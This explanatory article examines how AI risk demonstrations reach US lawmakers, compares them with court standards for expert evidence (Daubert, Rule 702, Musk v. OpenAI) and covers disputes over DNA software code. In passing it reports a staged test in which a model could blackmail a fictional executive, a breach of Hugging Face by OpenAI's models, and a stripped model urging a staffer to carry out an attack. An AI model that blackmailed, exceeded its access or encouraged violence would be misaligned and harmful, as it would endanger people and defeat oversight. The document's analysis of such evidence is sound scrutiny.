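# Standards of evidence for AI risk demonstrations in legislation and regulation

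## What is an AI risk demonstration, and how does it reach lawmakers?

An AI risk demonstration is any showing, live or reported, offered as evidence that an AI system can do something harmful or tends to do it. Academic researchers, government agencies and the companies that build the systems give such demonstrations. Members of the US Congress watched several in 2026 while debating bills to test, restrict or pause the most capable models. Congress has no equivalent of the rules courts have long used to decide whether an expert's method is sound enough to present to a jury, and it is an open question how good evidence should be before it shapes a law.

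On April 22, 2026, researchers and students from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) held a closed workshop for House members on Capitol Hill. NCITE is a University of Nebraska at Omaha center that works for the Department of Homeland Security. The group brought large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that lacked the safeguards that make mainstream chatbots refuse most requests for help with violence. Members and students typed in scenarios involving attacks and explosives, and NCITE (2026) reported that the models answered in detail.

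The fullest account of the session is the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a statement reprinting Politico's article. Rep. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it "spit out an answer in under three seconds." Rep. Gabe Evans said that the models answered even a question about making a nuclear bomb. In NCITE's research, users also asked a mainstream model and a stripped one to plan an attack on that summer's 250th-anniversary celebration in Washington. The mainstream model refused, and the stripped one produced step-by-step instructions.

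Several members said the session gave them new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Rep. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, stressed how easily anyone could get the tools and said in a committee video that they were on "kind of the black market." *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU, corrected Ogles by explaining that people download such models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary public websites. A law aimed at a black market would look quite different from one that governs what mainstream hosting sites may carry.

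The presenters used American and foreign models but concealed their names. This avoids telling the audience which models to seek out, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the exercise or checking whether the two models in the comparison differed only in their safeguards. If they were different products, the contrast between their answers could reflect other differences as well as the missing safeguards.

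Neither Politico nor NCITE reported any check of whether the answers were correct, or any comparison with an ordinary web search. A model can produce a wrong answer in three seconds as easily as a right one, and an answer about a nuclear bomb could be anything from a usable plan to a paraphrase of an encyclopedia. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, uses the word "uplift" for the difference between what a person could assemble from public sources and what the model provides, which is the measure missing here. By this definition, a confident but nonsensical answer provides no uplift, even if it looks alarming.

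Testers can roughly measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a web search would return. The article reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that studies terrorists' use of technology, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. For each prompt, the testers had software run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded how much more the model's response provided. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen of the models produced at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Two stripped models in the sample complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

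These numbers are evidence against the claim that the April answers must have been worthless. They don't show that the answers were good, since compliance measures willingness, and the article notes that removing safeguards can degrade a model's performance. The article also calls all of its figures lower bounds because testers asked each question once and never pressed after a refusal. That follows only if the graders did not overrate the answers.

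### Four kinds of evidence

The April workshop was a live demonstration, which is best at showing that something exists. One example is enough to prove that there are models without refusals and that a member of Congress with no special training can get one to answer. This was new to some of the audience, including Rep. Don Bacon, who had not heard of such models before NCITE showed them to him at a later session. But the presenters choose the models, and a handful of prompts in an afternoon can't show how often a model gives dangerous help or whether the help would work.

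A staged experiment is a test in which researchers build an artificial situation to see whether a model misbehaves in it, as Anthropic did when it gave a model the chance to blackmail a fictional executive. In most staged experiments nobody asks for the misconduct, whereas people in the workshop asked for harmful content and got it. A single run supports the claim that the behavior is possible under those conditions. If the researchers repeat the test many times and change one condition at a time, they can also say which conditions make the behavior more common. They need a further argument to show that the result carries over to ordinary use.

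Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when it is trying. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a 32-step cyberattack. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. A result like this supports the claim that a model has at least this much ability with the tools it was given. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because better elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability) might have raised it. Ability is also separate from willingness, since a model may decline to do something it knows how to do, or agree to do something and do it badly.

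Incident evidence consists of records of harmful AI behavior that nobody staged as a demonstration. Tech Against Terrorism tracks more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Such evidence can be used to rebut the objection that a danger is hypothetical. But it doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether the attacker would have managed without it, and a count of cases means little without knowing roughly how many people used the same tools harmlessly.

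Incident counts can also be too low, because arrests and prosecutions come months or years after the conduct. Undercounting is worse with stripped models because, as WYSU explains, they run on the user's own computer, where the developer can't see what anyone asks. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models modified by one common technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, but listings don't directly measure use. So a shortage of known attacks with stripped models would be poor evidence that they are safe.

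People who see one kind of evidence can easily draw a conclusion that requires another. After the April session, Ogles spoke of software that people could use to "build weapons of mass destruction." Ogles had seen a model that would discuss such things. Showing that it could help people build these weapons requires a capability evaluation in which experts check the answers, and showing that terrorists are already using it this way requires evidence of actual incidents.

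### How the evidence arrives

Lawmakers see many of these demonstrations in private. On May 13, 2026, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Claude Mythos, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. An aide who attended told Government Executive that members saw how the model can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities" (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). *New era of cyber threats*, a Politico report by Nickel and Miller (2026), quoted Rep. Lou Correa as saying more bluntly that the company had demonstrated "how to break into my bank account." He then described the model analyzing weaknesses in code that an attacker could use and "would be able to break in." Correa was inferring a theft from those weaknesses, since neither he nor the aide described a break-in at a real bank.

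People drew different conclusions from the same demonstration. The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the best American models for defense, while Garbarino wanted the government's civilian cyber defense agency to run Mythos on its networks and worried about how soon China would catch up. Anthropic was presenting its own product to a government that was a possible customer. The two were also in a legal dispute over the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which members asked about at the same session. None of this makes the demonstration misleading, but it is a reason to have someone outside the company run the model too.

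CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Ogles and Rep. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the briefing, and that staff were due to summarize it for another absent member. Members who weren't there could learn about the live demonstration only secondhand. Ogles planned a hearing on the subject, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

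NCITE returned on September 1, 2026, with seven laptop stations, and this time invited all of Congress. (Its account of that day describes the April session as one for the committee's 33 members; Politico had reported it as open to all House members.) The stations covered tasks such as proposing targets, creating propaganda and predicting an attack's outcome. According to NCITE (2026), one congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from a stripped model and then asked whether to go through with it. The model replied, "Yes, you should." The staffer called it "a real wake-up call." The exchange is disturbing, but language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single reply doesn't show whether the model would encourage an attacker nearly always or one time in twenty.

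Senator Bernie Sanders's private briefing for senators, set for September 16, relied on experts rather than demonstrations on laptops. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed three speakers for the hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. No AI company was on the program. Leaving the companies out removes one interested party but does not make the panel neutral, because the organizer still picks the speakers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reported that all four panelists at an earlier event Sanders convened agreed that warnings such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance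 of human extinction were not overstated, but their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes.

Closed sessions have advantages. One participant in the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums told Fortune (2023) that without cameras, the senators who came were there to learn, and nobody was looking for a partisan television moment. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the press had been shut out (Fortune, 2023). But a closed session can still allow some public scrutiny. Sen. Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* made public the statements from a session on AI risk, so outsiders could at least dispute what the participants had put in writing.

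At a public hearing, witnesses make their claims on the record, members of both parties question them openly, and rival experts can read the transcript and object. A federal agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish its proposal and invite written comments. Anyone may attach a study or test result to a comment, and others can respond to it. Bills in Congress have no equivalent public record of comments. Semafor reported that while senators were drafting a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2026, AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving staff feedback on text that the public could not see.

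Company reports reach lawmakers even without a live demonstration. At a House roundtable on April 16, 2026, nearly a month before the Mythos demonstration, many members worried about what Anthropic had announced about the model, according to Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). One member asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Incident disclosures reach lawmakers in the same way. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

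A bill unveiled after new evidence of AI risk may have been written before that evidence became public. Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous models, which its sponsors unveiled on July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the posted draft is dated July 13, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out, and the breach was not yet public then. The incident may have helped the bill gain support, but it can't have been the reason for writing it.

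### Admissibility, weight and the burden of proof

Lawyers have terms for the problems in these episodes. Admissibility is whether a court will let the decision-maker hear a piece of evidence at all. In a jury trial, the judge decides this first, and the jury may never learn about the evidence the judge excludes. To assess expert methods, federal judges use the Daubert factors, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993 and which include testing and error rates. A congressional committee has no judge to screen evidence. Its chair decides who presents, and members see whatever the presenters bring.

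Weight is how much a piece of evidence counts once the decision-maker has heard it. The April workshop deserves a good deal of weight on whether stripped models are easy to get, but very little on whether their answers work. These questions are hard to separate during a live demonstration, because a wrong answer is as vivid as a right one and looks the same to a person who can't judge the chemistry. Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, said at the September event that typing in an attack and watching the result is "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson." Allende meant this as praise, and was probably right about the effect on lawmakers.

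The burden of proof determines who has to prove what, how firmly, and therefore who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not; a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. People arguing about AI often assign the burden without saying so. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi saying of AI at a House hearing that "it should not be released until we know it's safe." Under that rule, the developer has to prove safety before releasing a model. Tegmark's call for an "FDA for AI," reported in Cirrone (2026), *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, implies a similar rule, since drug makers must show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. House Speaker Mike Johnson, by contrast, promised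 in September 2026 that Congress would "continue to assess," but did not commit to legislating. Under that approach, those who want a law have to make the case, and the model stays on the market if the evidence is inconclusive. The same demonstration could therefore be enough for Krishnamoorthi and fall well short for Johnson, even if they agreed about what it showed.

A finding of fact is a conclusion about how things are, such as whether a model gives accurate instructions for a bomb. A policy choice is a decision about what to do, and it depends on values and trade-offs as well as facts. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and give it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted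 at White House* (2026) reported that Cruz shared the concerns about safety but objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the department. He also wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal law that dealt with the patchwork of state laws. A better test of what the models can do would not have settled the senators' disagreement over who should hold that power.

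## What do courts require before they admit expert scientific evidence?

American courts have argued for about a century over when an expert's method is sound enough for a jury to hear about it. Their best-known early answer came from a murder case in Washington, DC. The defendant, James Frye, offered testimony from an expert who had given him a lie-detector test. The test measured systolic blood pressure, on the theory that lying stirs emotions that change it. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and Van Orsdel (1923) upheld that decision for the appeals court in *Frye v. United States*. He wrote that a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs," and found that the blood-pressure test had not.

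Under the general acceptance test, the judge only has to find out what specialists think of the science, not evaluate it. The drawback is that a sound new method is inadmissible until specialists accept it. The outcome also depends on whom the judge counts as a specialist. Dentists who match bite marks for a living may well accept bite-mark matching, while statisticians who read the same studies may not. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a psychiatry and law journal, the Frye standard was still the law in some jurisdictions, but a test under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 had largely replaced it.

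### The Daubert factors

The Supreme Court dropped the Frye test for federal courts in 1993, in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. Published human studies had found no link. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. Lower courts excluded this testimony because the field did not generally accept their approach. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, did not make general acceptance the whole test. A trial judge must make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable, which lawyers call gatekeeping.

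The Court suggested several things for a judge to consider, starting with whether a method "can be (and has been) tested." For example, bite-mark examiners claim they can recognize a human bite and identify whose teeth made it. Researchers can test this by showing examiners injuries whose cause is known to the researchers. The president's council of science advisers (PCAST) concluded in 2016 that examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite mark. The National Academies' *Emerging Areas of Science, Engineering, and Medicine for the Courts* (2021), an account of a workshop with federal and state judges, quotes that finding.

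Courts also consider peer review and publication. For years, fire investigators taught one another that a web of fine cracks in window glass pointed to arson with an accelerant. Later experiments showed that spraying hot glass with water produces the same cracks. Publication gives outsiders a chance to catch such a mistake, though it doesn't guarantee they will. At the National Academies workshop, the statistician Karen Kafadar asked whether courts gave peer review too much weight when journals vary so much in quality. Judge Patti Saris replied that judges consider the journal's quality and how many peer-reviewed studies agree.

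A judge should also ask about the method's "known or potential rate of error." In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people about 0.1 percent of the time, and wrongly excluded prints from the same person 7.5 percent of the time. A jury needs both numbers, because a wrong match can lead it to convict an innocent person and a wrong exclusion can lead it to clear a guilty one.

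Controlling standards are the written rules for carrying out a method. DNA laboratories follow detailed protocols, but an examiner comparing marks on two bullets decides whether they show "sufficient agreement," and the profession's guidelines don't specify how many matching marks are enough. Two careful examiners can therefore follow the same guidelines and reach different answers.

General acceptance remains as the last factor. For example, geneticists broadly accept comparing DNA from a single person's blood with a suspect's DNA, which counts in the method's favor. A judge may still exclude a generally accepted method or admit one that is not generally accepted.

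The Court called the inquiry "a flexible one," and judges do not add up these factors to get a score. It told judges to concentrate on principles and methods and leave the jury to decide whether the expert's conclusion was right. At trial, the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the expert and call rival witnesses, which the Court described as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. When the Bendectin families' case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied the new test and excluded their experts again.

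### From the data to the conclusion

In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to look beyond an expert's method and consider whether the data support the conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he had worked on. Among other studies, his experts cited research in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The electrician was an adult, had been exposed to far less and had a different kind of cancer. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony. It said a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered" and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word.

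Judges at the National Academies workshop described this step, from published findings to the case at hand, as the hardest part of the job. Judge Sarah Vance recalled a well-qualified epidemiologist who blamed a man's leukemia on very low exposure to benzene in gasoline. Published studies linked leukemia to high exposure. Vance read the studies one by one and held a full hearing on whether they supported a claim about low exposure. Rep. Andy Ogles's remark about weapons of mass destruction left a similar gap. (Courts have a separate rule, substantial similarity, for experiments that recreate an event, and separate rules for authenticating records.)

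Many experts rely on experience rather than a laboratory method that can be tested. Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) concerned a tire that blew out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert inspected the tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. To decide whether the driver had misused the tire, he counted how many of four signs of wear he saw. But the tire was badly worn, and he could not say whether it had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, scientific or not, and that experts must bring to court the "same level of intellectual rigor" that specialists use in their ordinary work.

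The Court also said in Kumho that the Daubert factors may or may not fit a particular kind of expertise. For example, a judge could reasonably ask even a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart whether others in the trade would accept the tester's methods, but asking for a published error rate might make less sense. In AI cases, some witnesses will rely on test results and others on decades of experience in the field. A judge can let both testify, but would have different reasons for trusting each.

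### Rule 702 since December 2023

These cases interpret Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. The federal courts' rule-makers added reliability requirements to the rule in 2000. They revised it again, effective December 1, 2023, largely because many judges had not applied the earlier version as written. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter to the committee that drafted the amendment, describes the revision.

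The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on enough facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Judges were already supposed to apply that standard, but many had treated a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as a question of weight, which they left to the jury. They asked only whether there was enough evidence for a jury to find the testimony reliable. Suppose a judge concludes that a new chemical test is probably unsound, though a reasonable juror could disagree. The amended rule requires the judge to exclude testimony based on the test, which the looser approach would have let the jury hear.

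The reporter's account also shows how hard it is to write a stricter rule for one kind of evidence. The work began with a telephone call in 2016 from Eric Lander, PCAST's co-chair, who wanted standards for forensic testimony. The reporter drafted a special rule that would have required empirical studies showing that a forensic method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate, along with proof that the particular witness could use it competently. The committee turned it down. Members worried that it overlapped with Rule 702, that nobody had a firm definition of "forensic," and that it singled out one profession when others were also questionable. (The committee later used the draft's number, 707, for a separate proposal on machine-generated evidence.)

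A proposal to ban overstatement explicitly also failed. According to the reporter's digest of federal criminal cases, forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of them. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and other critics feared endless quarrels over words such as "definitely." The committee settled for a small change in wording and an official note. Under the note, judges should keep each opinion within what the method can support and get an estimate of the error rate where possible. Experts who use subjective methods should avoid claiming complete certainty.

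According to the note, a judge does not have to make a finding about reliability if nobody objects. Courts depend on an opponent who has a reason to look for weaknesses and the money to hire someone who can find them. No such opponent was present when members of Congress watched stripped models and Claude Mythos in closed sessions.

### Are judges good scientific referees?

The main criticism of Daubert is that it requires judges with no scientific training to decide scientific questions. Rehnquist (1993) raised it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* itself. He agreed that judges have some gatekeeping responsibility, but did not think the rules required or allowed judges to become "amateur scientists." There is evidence for his worry. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges and reported in 2001 that only about one in twenty clearly understood error rates or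 falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific claim be open to disproof.

Critics add that judges apply the test unevenly. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* acknowledges that "there is language in Daubert for everyone", because a lenient judge can quote the passage on cross-examination and a strict one can quote the passage on gatekeeping. Appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge's choice. The same account says that most courts stuck to their precedents on forensic evidence even after the National Academy of Sciences and PCAST published damning reviews. As a result, a toxicologist with published studies can fail the test while a forensic examiner whose method has no known error rate passes it. *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, an article from the law firm DiCello Levitt, reported that 18 months after the amendment, lawyers and courts still disagreed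 about whether it had changed anything. Opponents of the amendment had feared that judges would take over the jury's job of finding facts.

Defenders answer that gatekeeping doesn't require a judge to do science. At the National Academies workshop, Judge Thomas Schroeder, who chaired the subcommittee on the amendment, compared a judge to a journal editor, who decides whether a manuscript meets the field's standards without having to agree with it. Baker and Hobart (2025) write in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual that federal judges consult on scientific evidence, that judges do not need to be coders but "need to know good questions to ask." Their list includes whether an AI model is being used for the purpose it was designed for and whether the fact finder understands its limitations.

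This reply works well when the problem is a missing test or an unexplained leap, since an outsider can spot either. It is weaker when qualified experts disagree about how to read the same data. A journal editor can send a manuscript to independent specialists, but a judge mostly hears from experts paid by the two sides. Judges may appoint a neutral expert, but the workshop's participants said they rarely do, because lawyers object and neutral experts are hard to find. Some judges question the rival experts together, which at least makes clear where they disagree. Without gatekeeping, the same questions would go to jurors, who usually know no more science than the judge and cannot go away and read the studies.

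### Stuart Russell's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

In 2026 a federal judge had to apply these rules to testimony about the dangers of AI. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable mission for profit. Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude him. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* reported that OpenAI's motion called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and that Altman had signed a declaration with him in 2023. The shared signature was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it isn't evidence that either man had a reliable method.

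At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI accepted Russell's credentials but argued that his opinions were personal views without adequate scientific authority. Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably let him testify, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. OpenAI's lawyer then argued more narrowly that Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, and that the figure might make jurors fear for their own families. (That compounds to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade.) Musk's side replied that the estimates came from industry leaders and served only to support Russell's view that the risk existed.

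Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on March 25, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), that Russell was qualified, and she assessed his four opinions separately. She admitted the first, that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, and the second, that without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI poses "substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction." OpenAI had objected that neither opinion concerned its own safety practices, but the judge found both directly related to Musk's theory of the case.

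Russell's third opinion was that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything, despite the risks. OpenAI said this opinion rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. Gonzalez Rogers admitted it because Russell had long experience in the field and cited the huge private investments in AI. Under Kumho, experience can be a sufficient basis for expert testimony, and Russell also had some evidence.

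She excluded the fourth opinion, that AI's risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody addressed them adequately. OpenAI had called it "speculative and unreliable," but she did not adopt that description. Her first reason was hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. The extinction probabilities were other people's, Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them, and an expert cannot simply repeat what others have said. She also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She applied the rule "to the extent" that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities.

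In the same order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI had objected that he used no accepted methodology and cherry-picked convenient factors. The court reasoned that Wazzan had explained the four considerations behind the estimate, that the circumstances were unusual, and that the charge of cherry-picking affected the estimate's weight, not its admissibility. (For that last point, Gonzalez Rogers relied on appeals decisions older than the 2023 amendment.) Wazzan stood behind his range, which many people would find rough, and could answer questions about how he got it. Russell could not do that for other people's estimates of the odds of extinction.

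The limit on Russell's testimony widened at trial. On April 30, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that mentioned catastrophic risk. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the March order had barred only numerical odds. This was a fair reading of Judge Gonzalez Rogers's reasons, though she had excluded the whole opinion. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she rejected Molo's argument and told him Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about breach of charitable trust. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, quoted her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day, but this one would not "get sidetracked."

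NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that when Molo said the jury should hear about scientifically accepted risks, the judge replied that Russell "can testify to the risks I've found credible." She was probably referring to the opinions she had already admitted, though the remark alone could sound like a finding that extinction is not a credible risk. She had made no such finding in March. She also said, "There are risks, sure," and the rest of what she said on April 30 was about keeping the trial on its subject.

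The judge based the limit on hearsay and prejudice in March and on the scope of the trial in April. The April ruling fits Rule 403 better than a strict test of relevance, since she had already held that AI's risks bore on Musk's case. Testimony about extinction would have done little to show whether OpenAI broke a promise, and it could easily have dominated the trial. Russell testified on May 4 about risks that included cyberattacks and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*. The jury later rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

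The judge did not find Russell's views on catastrophe unreliable, so opponents of a bill can't tell Congress that a court examined the science and rejected it. Supporters can't cite the case as an endorsement either, because letting Russell testify about misuse and malfunction did not mean that the judge agreed with him. In a hearing on a bill about catastrophic AI risk, the objection that the subject is a distraction no longer applies, but the objection to borrowed numbers does. A senator who hears that the chance of human extinction is 10 to 20 percent can reasonably ask who produced the estimate, from what evidence, and whether the witness is prepared to defend it.

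## How have courts handled evidence produced by new software?

Judges were deciding how to treat the output of complicated programs long before Congress saw a language model demonstrated. The longest run of cases concerns software that analyzes DNA mixed from several people. A private company usually owns the program and keeps its code secret, and the program's developers have also run many of the published tests. Lawmakers are in a similar position when an AI company reports on its own model.

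### What a likelihood ratio means

A crime laboratory examines DNA at a standard set of locations, or loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each person has at most two versions at a locus, one from each parent. If a bloodstain came from one person, an analyst can sometimes compare it with a suspect's DNA by hand. DNA from a gun that several people have touched is much harder to analyze. The analyst may find five versions at one locus and not know how many people left them. When there is very little DNA, some versions fail to show up and contamination can add others.

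Probabilistic genotyping software models these complications and reports a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the laboratory's measurements if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

The arithmetic is simple for a stain from one person. Suppose the suspect matches the stain at one locus, where 1 in 100 people would match. A match is certain if the suspect left the stain and has a 1 in 100 chance if a stranger did, so the likelihood ratio is 100. Three independent loci with the same odds give 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, and a few more raise the ratio into the trillions. For a mixture, the program has to replace these probabilities with estimates that depend on assumptions about missing DNA, contamination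 and the number of contributors.

People often misread a likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect left the DNA. If the ratio is 1,000 and a million people could have touched the gun, about a thousand of them would fit the evidence as well as the suspect does. Without other evidence, the odds are then roughly a thousand to one that someone else left the DNA. The ratio also doesn't show how or when the DNA got onto the gun.

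Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a particular DNA mixture. Cybergenetics (2022), the Pittsburgh company that makes a program called TrueAllele, presented results from nine methods applied to the same data from a California murder case. The ratios ranged from ten thousand to more than a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). Older, simpler methods gave the lowest figures, but even TrueAllele and its main competitor, STRmix, differed by a factor of about 66. All nine results pointed toward the defendant, but with a similar spread on a weaker sample, the choice of method could determine whether the evidence did so.

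### The fight over TrueAllele's source code

That California case concerned a woman's 1977 murder. Prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs in 2012 after a DNA match, and his lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code. The trial judge ordered the software's developer to produce it, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2015. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, an opinion column, quotes the defense expert's view that the code was "the only satisfactory and professionally recommended way" to assess the analysis fully.

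The appeals court thought the expert already understood TrueAllele's method well enough from patents and published articles. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, object that a description of a method fits many possible programs, and that an error may exist in only one of them. They add that the defense has to show why it needs the code, but often can't do that without seeing it. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016. In 2018, another California appeals court denied a defendant the STRmix program, its source code and its developer's internal validation studies, according to Justia's summary of *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*.

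In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result on TrueAllele, holding that Pickett's expert should have the code before the trial judge ruled on whether the method was generally accepted. Police officers in Jersey City had seen two men fire into a crowd, killing one person. The state laboratory could not interpret the DNA from the guns by its usual methods. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask, but did not link the other defendant to any of the samples.

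The prosecution had offered to let the defense's expert read the code under tight restrictions. The expert could take only handwritten notes, under supervision, and the defense would automatically owe $1 million if anyone mishandled the material. Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's developer, had said that the program ran to about 170,000 lines and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He meant that the code would be of little use to the defense, but the judges took his estimate as proof that supervised reading was no real access, since the expert also needed to run and test the code. They told the trial judge to protect the company's secrets with a court order, as judges do in patent cases.

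The New Jersey Appellate Division also looked at who had tested TrueAllele. Since 2009, Cybergenetics and crime laboratories had carried out 36 validation studies, and peer-reviewed journals had published seven of them. Perlin was an author of six, and the seventh acknowledged his professional guidance. Four of the seven used mixtures made in a laboratory from known DNA. The other three used samples from criminal cases, which are more realistic, but nobody can be sure whose DNA they contain. A group that studies technology and justice added that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

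Eighteen other courts had already refused to order an independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges traced many of those rulings to a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that relied on two studies without mentioning that Perlin had worked on both. Later courts cited that decision, and then one another, building what the judges called a "house of cards." The New Jersey judges themselves misread the likelihood ratio. They described it as the probability that one person contributed compared with the probability that another did, which turns the ratio into odds of guilt.

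Their best evidence that code should be read came from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the office to produce FST's code, reviewers found that the program dropped some loci from the calculation without notifying the user. It dropped a locus when the DNA versions found there together made up more than 97 percent of those in the population. Such a locus reveals little, since almost anyone would fit, but leaving it out can still change the ratio. Computer scientists told the New Jersey court that the hidden step tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

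The published papers and validation materials for FST did not describe this step, and programmers may have added it after a validation study. If so, the study tested a different program from the one analysts later used. The medical examiner's office stopped using FST.

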